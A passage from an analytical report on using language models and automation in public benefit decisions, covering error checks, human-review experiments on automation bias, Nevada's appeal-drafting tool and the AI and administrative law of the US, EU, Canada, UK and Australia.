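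The conversation that Vals AI publishes shows another limit. The client asks how long unused benefits stay on a payment card in Missouri after eligibility ends. The tested model found that federal law allows two methods, reported it could not confirm which one Missouri used, and advised the client to plan for the stricter one. That was a sensible response to the uncertainty, but the notes behind the question specify Missouri's method, so a grader following them would presumably deduct marks.

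Vals AI's design could test for premature decisions if the simulated client sometimes replied "I don't know" about a fact that the rule requires. Testers could then count how often the model classified the person as eligible or ineligible anyway.

### Warning signs in individual cases

Once a system handles live claims, ordinary software can check every case for a few signs of trouble:

- The model received fewer pages or characters than the file contains.
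- The system issued a decision while a required field was empty or "unknown".
- An extracted value differs from an official record, or the same value appears in many unrelated cases.
- The share of cases deferred drops suddenly, especially after a change of model or prompt.

Each of the first three would have caught an error in the veterans' department's contract review. The fourth is a reason to stop and rerun the original test. All four help only if someone acts on them, and the second works only if the agency has listed the facts the rule requires.

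Official records can have gaps too. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide to improper denials of unemployment benefits, lists inaccurate or incomplete wage reports among the causes. A mismatch with a database should therefore lead to a question. Robodebt treated unexplained mismatches as debts, and a language model with access to the same tax records could repeat that mistake.

### Repeated runs, second models and confidence

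Running the same case several times can reveal a borderline decision. Pavlíček and colleagues had the smaller Qwen model read each claim's evidence five times, with the passages in a different order each time. All five verdicts agreed on only 200 of the 300 claims. An agency could send cases with conflicting verdicts to a person, although five readings cost about five times as much as one.

Agreement between repeated readings of a claim is much weaker evidence than disagreement. The single reading and the majority of five were both wrong on 94 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 81 of them. A model that treats missing information as a "no" will deny an incomplete claim every time, so its readings will agree even if the denial is wrong.

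A second model may catch errors that running the same model again does not. Demir accepted Gemini's choice of holding only if pplx-decider chose the same one. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, while needless reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added only about 1% to the cost.

This works only if the two models make different mistakes. Let c be the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong, and e the share expected from their accuracy alone if their errors were independent. Pavlíček and colleagues measure shared error by

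κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

A κ of 0 means the two models' errors coincide no more often than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they fall on exactly the same cases. The two sizes of Qwen had a κ of 0.52. The larger Qwen and Gemma, a Google model of similar size, had a κ of 0.78, so buying the second model from another company does not guarantee an independent check. An agency can calculate κ from its own test files before it relies on a pair of models.

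A model's high confidence does not show that the file contains enough evidence for a decision. Demir's test compared randomly chosen pairs of questions, one with the right holding and one without it. The decision models gave "none of these" a higher probability on the question without it between 73% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful for deciding which cases to check first, but it would let many premature decisions through. Demir also cites an audit in which Jev's confidence could stay high even when the model had no relevant information.

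### Re-deciding a random sample

The most reliable check is to draw decisions at random and have experienced adjudicators decide the cases again. They should work from the original documents, without seeing the system's answer, and contact the people involved if anything is missing. The sample should include grants and deferrals as well as denials, because any of them can be wrong.

US unemployment agencies already do much of this in their quarterly quality audits. Ho and colleagues report that large states sample 100 decisions for each audit and small states at least 60. Half of the decisions concern why the worker's job ended, and the rest concern other issues, such as whether the worker is looking for a new job.

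A separate federal programme looks for wrongful denials. According to *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, a US Department of Labor document, each state investigates at least 150 denials of each of three types every year. Investigators review the agency's records and contact claimants, employers and others to verify facts or obtain new ones. They can therefore find denials that were wrong because nobody had asked the right question, which a review of the records alone might miss. If a state found no premature decisions among 150 denials of one type, the rate for that type would probably be below 2%.

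Random checks can reveal widespread problems that individual complaints do not. Ho and colleagues report that 34% of SNAP denials were improper in 2019 and 45% in 2023. These figures include procedural faults such as inadequate notice, so an improper denial does not always mean that the household qualified for food assistance. The figures cover the whole programme and do not measure the effect of language models, but an agency needs a comparable figure for its existing process before it can tell whether a new system makes better or worse decisions.

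### What appeals miss

Appeals require no extra sampling by the agency, and a reversal often shows which fact was missing. But people appeal only if they understand the decision, know they can challenge it and have the time. Ho and colleagues argue that modern benefit systems cannot rely on a few litigants to show whether the systems treat everyone fairly.

Suppose a system issues 1,000 premature denials in a year, 10% of the claimants appeal and 60% of those win. The agency sees

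1,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 60 reversals

If a more confusing letter halves the number of appeals, there will be only 30 reversals, although the system is no better than before. When an advice centre helps more people to appeal, reversals rise even if the decisions have not changed. This is one reason the growing error count at the veterans' department is hard to interpret.

Claimants have no reason to appeal a premature grant, so the error may come to light only when the agency asks for the money back, perhaps years later. To make appeal results more useful, staff can record for each reversal whether the decisive fact was missing from the original file, was in the file but never reached the model, or reached the model and had no effect on the decision.

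## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Audits and appeals find a premature decision only after it has affected someone. A person who checks the model's output beforehand could stop the decision, and agencies that use these tools usually promise such a check. Its value depends on how often reviewers notice that a suggestion is wrong.

### An experiment with planted errors

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and other programmes, but they don't decide claims.

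The researchers first built a set of 770 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, based on errors that auditors had found in real cases. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and at least two experts in SNAP quality control confirmed each answer. One question asks whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An older client on Social Security can, but a younger one without a disability cannot.

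Each caseworker answered 45 questions, drawn from 89 of the 770, and the researchers asked them not to use Google or a chatbot. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a suggested answer that appeared on the screen as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had used language models to prepare a correct suggestion for every question and a wrong one for 35 of them, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

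| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The best suggestions raised accuracy by 27 percentage points. Even poor ones helped on average, because caseworkers on their own got only about half of these hard questions right. The next table covers the 35 questions that had both a correct and a wrong suggestion.

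| Difficulty | Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 11 | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 20 | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on the easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer by themselves. Accuracy there fell from 75% to 30%, a drop of about 60%, although Gosciak and colleagues describe it as about two-thirds. Four questions are too few for a precise estimate, but accuracy on the medium questions fell by a similar proportion.

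These figures also show how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. If a is the share of its suggestions that are correct, it improves answers to easy questions only when

a × 85.4% + (1 − a) × 29.7% > 75%

which requires a to be above 81%. The same calculation gives 56% for medium questions and 17% for hard ones. A chatbot that was right 70% of the time at every level would therefore help with the harder questions and make answers to the easy ones worse. Government adjudicators specialise in fewer programmes than these caseworkers, so more of the questions would be easy for them and they would need a more accurate tool.

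The calculation assumes that people treat a suggestion the same way however good the chatbot is, and the experiment broadly supports this. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. The correlation between the chatbot's accuracy as caseworkers perceived it and its actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. Caseworkers with more years of experience did only slightly better.

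Caseworkers also ignored good advice. When every chatbot suggestion was correct, they still got only 65% of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it the larger problem as chatbots improve. Urging caseworkers to trust the chatbot more would not solve it safely, because those who cannot tell good suggestions from bad would accept more of both.

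The experiment probably made errors harder to catch than usual, because the researchers picked the most plausible wrong suggestion for each question and the caseworkers had no policy manual or case file to check. But the caseworkers did not have to write prompts or deal with a client at the same time. Every question had a correct answer among its options, so the results show how people respond to wrong advice but are only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a ruling on an incomplete file.

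### The same trial under another name

The experiment grew out of a real chatbot built by Nava, a company that develops technology for government programmes. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports Nava's evaluation, including a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers. All five people who wrote the Los Angeles paper also worked on Nava's report, so this is evidently the same trial and should count once. Nava therefore helped to evaluate its own product, although university researchers took part and the suggestions did not come live from its chatbot.

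Nava reports that its chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40%. This appears to be a relative gain, since the average increase of 21 percentage points over a base of 49% is about 43%. When Gosciak and colleagues ran Nava's chatbot on the 89 questions, it answered 85% correctly in multiple-choice form and 76% when it had to write its own answer, which is closer to real use.

Nava also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, roughly one a week, and use declined over time. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the chatbot made the work less burdensome, but Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a short summary of the evaluation, presents reduced learning costs as an established result.

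### Earlier research on automation bias

Before language models, researchers studied how officials responded to statistical scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, examined a child welfare hotline where software scored the risk in each case. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. Unlike the Los Angeles caseworkers, they had information about the family besides the score.

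In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In one experiment, they were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, a pattern the researchers call "selective adherence". This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert to bias.

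The Dutch and Los Angeles results are compatible. The Dutch researchers asked whether people trust a machine more than an expert, while Gosciak and colleagues asked whether people accept wrong answers at all. The Los Angeles caseworkers might have followed a mistaken colleague just as often, but the experiment had no group that received advice from a colleague.

Selective adherence could be a particular problem with incomplete files. Suppose a file doesn't explain why a young worker left a job, and a model writes that he quit without good cause. An official who already expects this of young workers may see no reason to ask him why he left.

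Recent evidence on language models is also mixed. Magesh and colleagues cite a trial in which software engineers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Gosciak and colleagues cite research showing that a person and an AI working together tend to do worse than the better of the two working alone. So a human check can catch a good tool's errors, but it can also make the results worse.

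### Helping an official ask questions

The Colorado tool that Magesh and colleagues tested helped adjudicators write follow-up questions and never suggested a ruling. It used two small versions of Llama 3, which the researchers had trained further on the state's past unemployment claims. The first model read the claim and listed topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the worker had fallen asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among these topics or typed other instructions, and the second model drafted questions for the worker or the employer. The adjudicator could then edit, delete or add questions.

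The eight adjudicators produced 788 drafts, some with the tool and some without. Six reviewers from the state's quality assurance team and senior management compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing how each had been written. Over 750 comparisons, they showed no clear preference for drafts written with the tool (p = 0.37, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance). The tool may have sped up claims that were already quick, but on complex ones adjudicators used the time they saved for editing, so the average time barely changed.

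All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, though only half believed it saved time. An agency that had relied on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the tool worked.

Two of the adjudicators said that the tool often helped them find topics they might have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and the reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts. Their drafts were weaker than their colleagues' without the tool but no weaker with it. A result from two people only justifies running a larger trial, perhaps with newly hired staff, who have the most to learn about which questions to ask.

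Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. Adjudicators sent the tool's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded it. In 202 comparisons, the reviewers preferred the edited drafts to unedited ones. This shows that the adjudicators were paying attention, but unlike Gosciak and colleagues, the researchers did not plant faulty drafts. An adjudicator can improve the wording of every question and still overlook a topic that the tool left out.

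A suggested question generally does less harm than a suggested ruling. If a tool suggests asking Ms Ortiz who pays for her heating when the answer is already in the file, she loses some time, but if it suggests denying her claim and the official agrees, she loses the allowance and has to appeal. Her answer to a question also adds evidence that can correct a wrong assumption by the tool. The official can also see from the question that a fact is missing, which a confident ruling would hide.

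Questions can still mislead. A list of four questions may look complete even if a fifth, decisive question is missing. A question can also contain an unsupported assumption. For example, a form might include the question "Why did you refuse the new schedule?" when nothing in the worker's file shows that he refused it.

Some products question claimants and also summarise or analyse their cases for officials. *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), a press release from the vendor, Novatio Solutions, describes a tool running on Google's Gemini that questions claimants in a conversation, then gives adjudicators a case summary, a timeline and "relevant legal insights". Novatio took the tool from concept to production in nine weeks. The release gives no measured results, though a Utah official hoped the tool would reduce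 follow-up calls. The tool's questions could help complete the file, but a summary or legal analysis can steer an official towards an outcome, so an agency would also have to test those parts with planted errors.

### What a reviewer needs

The experiments and the earlier cases suggest five conditions for a useful review. None of the studies tested all five together.

A reviewer who reads only the model's summary cannot tell when it omits a document. Linking each fact in the summary to its source page makes checking faster. Gosciak and colleagues suggest having chatbots quote policy documents word for word for the same reason, but note that this depends on staff having the time and motivation to check. But links lead only to pages the model used, so the reviewer also needs a list of everything in the file.

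Reviewers can act much more easily on a list of missing facts, with entries such as "Who pays for heating: unknown", than on a fluent paragraph that never mentions heating. SPEC, the checklist method tested on the Colorado questions, already produces such a list. The list should start from the requirements of the rule, because a list of only the gaps the model identified will omit the ones it missed.

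Adjudicators may write better questionnaires when they have enough time. In the Colorado trial, the reviewers preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without the tool to those the state had originally sent for the same claims, by 56% to 26%. Neither set involved a model. The trial adjudicators had no backlog, but they were also experienced and knew that researchers were studying them, so time may explain only part of the difference.

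Reviewers need the authority to reject a model's suggestions. The acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities objected to some of the grant cancellations, but DOGE staff overruled him. A reviewer in that position can notice every error without preventing any. Authority can also be weak in practice if rejecting a suggestion requires a long explanation but accepting it takes one click, or if time spent on rejections counts against a production target.

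If officials write down their own view before they see the tool's suggestion, they have something to compare it with, and the agency can see which decisions the tool changed. If officials handled 200 claims this way, for example, and experienced adjudicators later established the right outcome for each, the agency could also check whether those changes were correct.

| First judgement | Decision after seeing the suggestion | Claims |
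|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 138 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 |

In this invented example, 150 of the first judgements and 168 of the final decisions were right, so accuracy rose from 75% to 84%. But the overall figure does not show that the tool also led officials to abandon 12 correct decisions. The available judgements must include "cannot decide yet", or officials will have to guess on incomplete files before the model does.

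Officials must read the file to record a judgement before seeing the tool's draft, which may use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. An agency could require this step only for proposed denials and a random sample of claims. It could also add closed cases with deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. This would not affect any claimant's outcome, and the agency would learn how well its own reviewers perform instead of relying on an experiment in Los Angeles.

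### Staffing at the veterans' department

Robert Orifici, a technology official at the Department of Veterans Affairs, told Congress in 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Representative Nikki Budzinski said at the same hearing that the department had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, according to FedScoop. She also accused it of punishing staff who miss production targets while giving them unreliable tools.

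Both statements can be true. An employee can decide every claim while having less and less time for each one. The average time available is

time per claim = reviewers × hours each / claims

If an office has 100 reviewers who each work 120 hours a month and together decide 24,000 claims, they have 30 minutes per claim. If the office loses 20 reviewers and the number of claims rises to 30,000, the time per claim falls to about 19 minutes. A person still decides every claim, but has about a third less time to open the original records.

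Reviews at the department did not necessarily become superficial when it lost examiners, because an examiner may need less time per claim if automation gathers the evidence correctly. To judge this, Congress would need to know how long examiners spend on each file, how often they open the original records and how often they depart from what the software prepared. A department could publish these figures to show that its employees make the decisions.

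Orifici's assurance also covers only disability claims, not the automated approvals of survivors' benefits.

### Nevada's plan to draft appeal decisions

Nevada plans to use a language model in appeals of unemployment benefit rulings. In these appeals, an official called a referee holds a hearing and then writes a decision. The state's employment agency (DETR) had more than 10,000 appeals outstanding in 2024, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. Officials said that writing up an appeal took an average of three hours, and that a Google system could produce a ruling in five minutes.

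Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes the original plan. The system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, retrieve relevant state law and earlier appeals, and recommend that the referee approve, deny or modify the claim. The referee would sign the decision or, if they disagreed, revise it, and the agency would investigate any discrepancy. These investigations could expose faults in the system, but they also make disagreeing more work than signing.

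Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised savings would appear only if the review was "very cursory". The five minutes do not include the review, which adds 10 to 30 minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A decision would therefore take 15 to 35 minutes in all, which is far less than three hours but longer than the 10 minutes that some simple appeals take without the tool.

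Whether half an hour is enough depends largely on who does the review. A referee who held the hearing has already heard the witnesses and may have reached a view, so the tool might mostly save typing. Someone who was not there would have to read the transcript and exhibits, which could easily take more than 30 minutes in a complicated case. Under the 2024 plan, a state employee would check the ruling. According to the 2026 account, the referee must sign it and two state workers take part. Nevada could protect the referee's judgement with little extra work by having referees record their findings on each disputed fact at the end of the hearing, before they open the draft.

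In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, said both faults had since been fixed. The missing information is harder for a reviewer to catch than the wrong citation, as omissions usually are.

The contract with Google requires the tool to produce decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten, and Nevada wants a somewhat higher rate. At 90%, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong. If referees caught 80 of those, 20 wrong decisions would go out, and if they caught 30, 70 would go out. The state has not published what share of errors referees catch. The 90% figure could also overstate the tool's accuracy if the staff who judged the drafts were inclined to accept them, so the fairest test would have them decide the old appeals without seeing the tool's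 answer.

Mistakes at this stage are hard to undo. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact. If a referee signs a draft with an invented fact in it, the court may have to leave the decision in place.

Official accounts of the tool's progress conflict. Nevada approved the contract in August 2024. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by Nevada DETR, described "early results", including decision times cut by up to 75% and more consistent rulings. But in March 2026 the agency was still preparing to launch the tool "in the coming weeks". Disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch, and Sewell said that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was taking much longer than expected. By then the state had spent about $1.1 million of a planned $2.6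 million. Because the tool had not yet launched, the 75% figure cannot describe routine use on live appeals, though it may come from tests.

In *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion column in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll stated that Nevada had rolled out the tool. The column gives no launch date or results and relies on the earlier reporting, so it is weak evidence that the tool is in use. Driscoll argues that referees who keep rejecting drafts will know they are slowing a process designed for speed. If the tool is in use, the share of drafts that referees change would be an early test of his argument. The test would be stronger if the agency compared that share with the error rate in a sample of cases that other referees had decided without the tool.

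## What the law requires of public bodies

Nevada's referees are supposed to sign every decision that a model drafts, but a signature does not always satisfy the law. Several governments have rules for their own use of AI or automation. Most of these rules cover the system as a whole, including how an agency tests and supervises it. Duties about individual files usually come from older privacy and administrative law, so an agency can follow every AI rule and still decide a claim before it has the records it needs.

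The table compares the rules as of December 2026, using two versions of Ms Ortiz's claim. In the first, the record is truncated, meaning the agency has her gas bill but its software cuts the file before that page reaches the model. In the second, the record is silent, meaning it contains no bill because nobody asked her for one. M-25-21 is a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), and the GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

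| Rules | Decisions covered | Data about the case | Testing | Human review | Notice, reasons and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 (in force) | Federal decisions with AI output as a "principal basis" | A summary of the data used in operation | Before use and afterwards | Oversight suited to the use | Appeal "when appropriate", no duty to disclose AI |
| US merit-staffing rules (in force) | State unemployment claims | No rule | No rule | Civil servants decide | Left to other laws |
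| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from 2 December 2027) | Public benefits, among others | Relevant and sufficiently representative | By the provider, plus the agency's own rights assessment | Trained staff who can override | Notice and an explanation |
| GDPR (in force) | Solely automated decisions | Accurate, adequate and up to date | Impact assessment if the risk is high | Safeguards set by national law | Information about the logic |
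| Canada's directive (in force) | Federal systems that make or assist decisions | Relevant, accurate and up to date | Before use and afterwards | Required at the two higher impact levels | Notice, explanation and recourse |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act (in force) | Decisions without meaningful human involvement | As under the GDPR | As under the GDPR | On request | Information and a right to contest |
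| Australia's Privacy Act (new duty from 10 December 2026) | Decisions that software makes or substantially contributes to | Accurate, up to date, complete and relevant | No rule | No rule | A general description in the privacy policy |

M-25-21 and the EU AI Act exclude software that only applies rules written by people. Robodebt worked this way, so neither would have covered it. The GDPR and the Canadian and UK rules depend on what part people play in the decision, so they cover fixed-rule systems as well as language models.

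### Training data and the file in the prompt

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers to train, validate and test a system on data that is relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. A developer could meet this standard with thousands of well-documented past claims, and the model could still deny Ms Ortiz's claim without any evidence about her heating. A regulator could reply that completeness depends on the purpose, so a system for real claims needs data that includes claims with incomplete records.

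Under Article 26, an agency that controls the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. "Representative" suits a collection of cases better than a single file, and the article does not use the word "complete". The duty could apply when the agency's software truncates a file, because the agency controls how the software does this. It is harder to apply when an applicant leaves information out, because she controls what she submits.

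M-25-21 requires an agency to summarise the data it uses in training, testing and operation, and to judge whether that data is fit for purpose. Data used in operation would include case files, but one summary for the whole system would not show that a particular file was missing a page.

Older privacy laws address incomplete records directly. The US Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to keep the records they use for decisions about individuals as accurate, relevant, timely and complete as is reasonably necessary for fairness. Canada's Privacy Act and Australia's privacy principles also require agencies to take reasonable steps to make such information complete. Under the GDPR, people have the right to have incomplete data about themselves completed.

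These duties have limits. The US act protects citizens and permanent residents but not companies with government contracts, and a person can win damages only if the agency's failure was intentional or wilful. An agency could also argue that its own file was complete and only the model's copy was incomplete. Robodebt ran for more than four years even though Australia's completeness duty was in force throughout.

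### The US federal memorandum

OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or significant effect on, for example, someone's access to government services. The memo presumes that several kinds of use are high-impact, including deciding benefit claims, checking continued eligibility, detecting fraud and setting penalties. An official who concludes that one of these uses is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

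For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, if necessary by querying a vendor's model and observing its answers
- write an impact assessment, which an uninvolved reviewer within the agency examines and the official accepting the risk signs
- monitor the system for harm and for changes in its data or context
- train the staff who act on its output
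- provide human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

The memo is dated 3 April 2025, about two weeks after Sahil Lavingia wrote the contract script at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), so it did not apply to that script. If it had, a test on full-length contracts could have exposed the truncation. But the memo does not require agencies to test systems on incomplete files, so a system could pass on short, complete files and then fail on one that is truncated or omits a required fact. A fail-safe could block any decision while a required fact is unknown, but the memo leaves the design of the fail-safe to the agency.

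Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt in or out where possible. The officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must justify each waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and must normally publish a summary. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a veteran could not sue merely because the VA had skipped a test.

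Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the practices or stop using the tools. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The VA had filled in the nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA claimed that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

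Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying tools as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. Either change may have been correct, but the inventories alone don't show why the earlier classification was wrong. Waivers were rare. FedScoop describes one, for the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though the Department of Energy did not class that tool as high-impact.

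The Department of Health and Human Services was among the agencies that had neither replied nor published an update. It is responsible for WISeR, Medicare's AI-assisted review of treatment requests. Under M-25-21, AI is presumed to be high-impact when it is a principal basis for allocating care under public insurance.

### Who may decide an unemployment claim

M-25-21 does not apply to the state agencies that handle unemployment claims. These agencies must follow federal merit-staffing rules, which require them to hire staff for their ability and to protect staff from political pressure. Congress introduced the requirement in 1939 after reports of long payment delays and incompetent political appointees.

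Ho and colleagues describe federal guidance that gives states conflicting instructions about automation. A Department of Labor letter from January 2021 reserves several tasks for merit staff, including advising a claimant on eligibility, analysing facts to reach a decision and making the decision. It also bars states from letting automated systems determine overpayments or fraud. But a 2012 handbook notes that some states automate decisions on limited issues, such as whether a claimant is available for work. It allows this only if the facts lead to a single conclusion. Otherwise, an adjudicator must step in.

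The handbook's condition is closer than the AI rules to a test for an incomplete file. If an unknown fact could change the outcome, the facts allow more than one conclusion, and the case should go to a person. This would catch a record that is silent on such a fact if the software detected the gap. It might miss a truncated record, because if the missing part is a letter that contradicts the rest of the file, the remaining evidence can appear to support a single conclusion.

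The narrower rule for SNAP, the food assistance programme, requires merit staff to conduct the eligibility interviews and certify applicants. A study for the federal agency that runs SNAP took this to mean that a worker must make the final decision in every case, although the regulation does not use those words. States must also report a substantial increase in their reliance on automation. Ho and colleagues point out that the law may leave a loophole, because it requires "personnel" to be merit staff and software is not personnel.

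Merit-staffing rules determine who makes a decision but not what that person must read, so a civil servant who signs a draft based on an incomplete file may still comply. Nevada's tool is harder to classify because a model analyses the facts before a referee makes the decision.

### European Union

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if a public authority intends to use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The main duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027. Under the Act's transitional rules, public authorities may have until August 2030 to make a system comply if it was already in use and its design does not change significantly.

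The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it to log events automatically (Article 12) and to allow human oversight (Article 14), and must supply instructions for use (Article 13). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the logs for at least six months and tell claimants that it uses the system.

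The provider's instructions give an agency the best chance of catching a truncated record. Article 13 requires the instructions to specify the input data where appropriate, so a provider could state the maximum length of a file. An agency that fed in longer files would then breach its duty to follow the instructions. If the provider stated no limit, the agency would have to find the problem through its own monitoring.

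Before first use, a public body must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights (Article 27). It must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. A careful assessment would cover applicants who often lack documents, such as people paid in cash, but the article contains nothing about incomplete files.

Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a harmful decision and of the decision's main elements. If the agency told Ms Ortiz that it had denied her claim because she did not pay for heating, she would know to send the gas bill. This right applies only if the system is classified as high-risk, so claimants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

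Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. National law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated process actually used their data. The court suggested that an explanation could include how different data would have changed the result. A claimant could learn from this which missing fact mattered.

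Germany's Social Code has one of the clearest national safeguards. It allows a fully automated benefit decision only if nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the applicant has provided but the automated process would miss. This second rule would cover details lost when an applicant's gas bill is truncated. If the record lacks a relevant fact altogether, the authority's general duty to investigate the facts itself would apply.

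### Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client, including tools that only assist an official's judgement. Before launching a system, the department must publish an impact assessment that assigns it one of four impact levels. A person must make the final decision at the top two levels, but the system can decide alone at the lower two, where the effects are easier to reverse. Systems that predated the directive's latest revision had until June 2026 to meet the new requirements.

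The department must check that the data the system uses is relevant, accurate and up to date. Any explanation owed to a person should describe the client data the system used and the main factors behind the decision. An applicant could notice from the explanation that her gas bill was missing, but only after the decision. Neither rule clearly requires the system to ask for a fact that nobody has supplied. Because the directive is an internal government policy, a claimant would normally challenge the decision itself in court. The decision may be unreasonable if the official ignored evidence in the record.

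In the United Kingdom, new rules on automated decisions under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect in February 2026. An agency can now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it informs them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information, such as those on disability benefits. These safeguards can correct a decision based on a record that is cut off or lacks relevant information, but only after the agency has made the decision and only if the claimant responds.

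The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a government policy separate from the Act. Central departments must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The standard therefore covers many decision-support tools, but the records describe each tool in general, not the information it processed in a particular case.

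Since the *Tameside* case of 1976, English courts have had a more demanding rule, which requires a public decision-maker to take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the legal question. This duty could apply to both versions of Ms Ortiz's claim, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Asking for one decisive bill would usually be reasonable, though the duty does not require every possible enquiry.

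Australia's Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor it. The government began consulting on such a framework in November 2024. A new, more modest duty in the Privacy Act starts on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Act must then describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially contributes to, and the kinds of personal information it uses. A privacy policy covering Robodebt could have disclosed that software calculated debts from tax data without revealing that the fortnightly income figures were averages.

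Australian social security law already lets the government use computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the responsible official's own. A person who disputes one can seek an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can consider new evidence. Mr Doyle, the worker with no earnings while on benefit, could bring his payslips to the tribunal, but he would have to know that averaging had caused the debt.

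### When a tool only "supports" the decision

Many of these duties depend on whether a tool makes the decision or only supports the official who makes it. OMB says in a footnote to its memo that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. The memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact also excludes such AI, because it covers only AI that serves as a principal basis. OMB recognises that AI can create risks when it only informs a decision, but sets no minimum practices for such uses.

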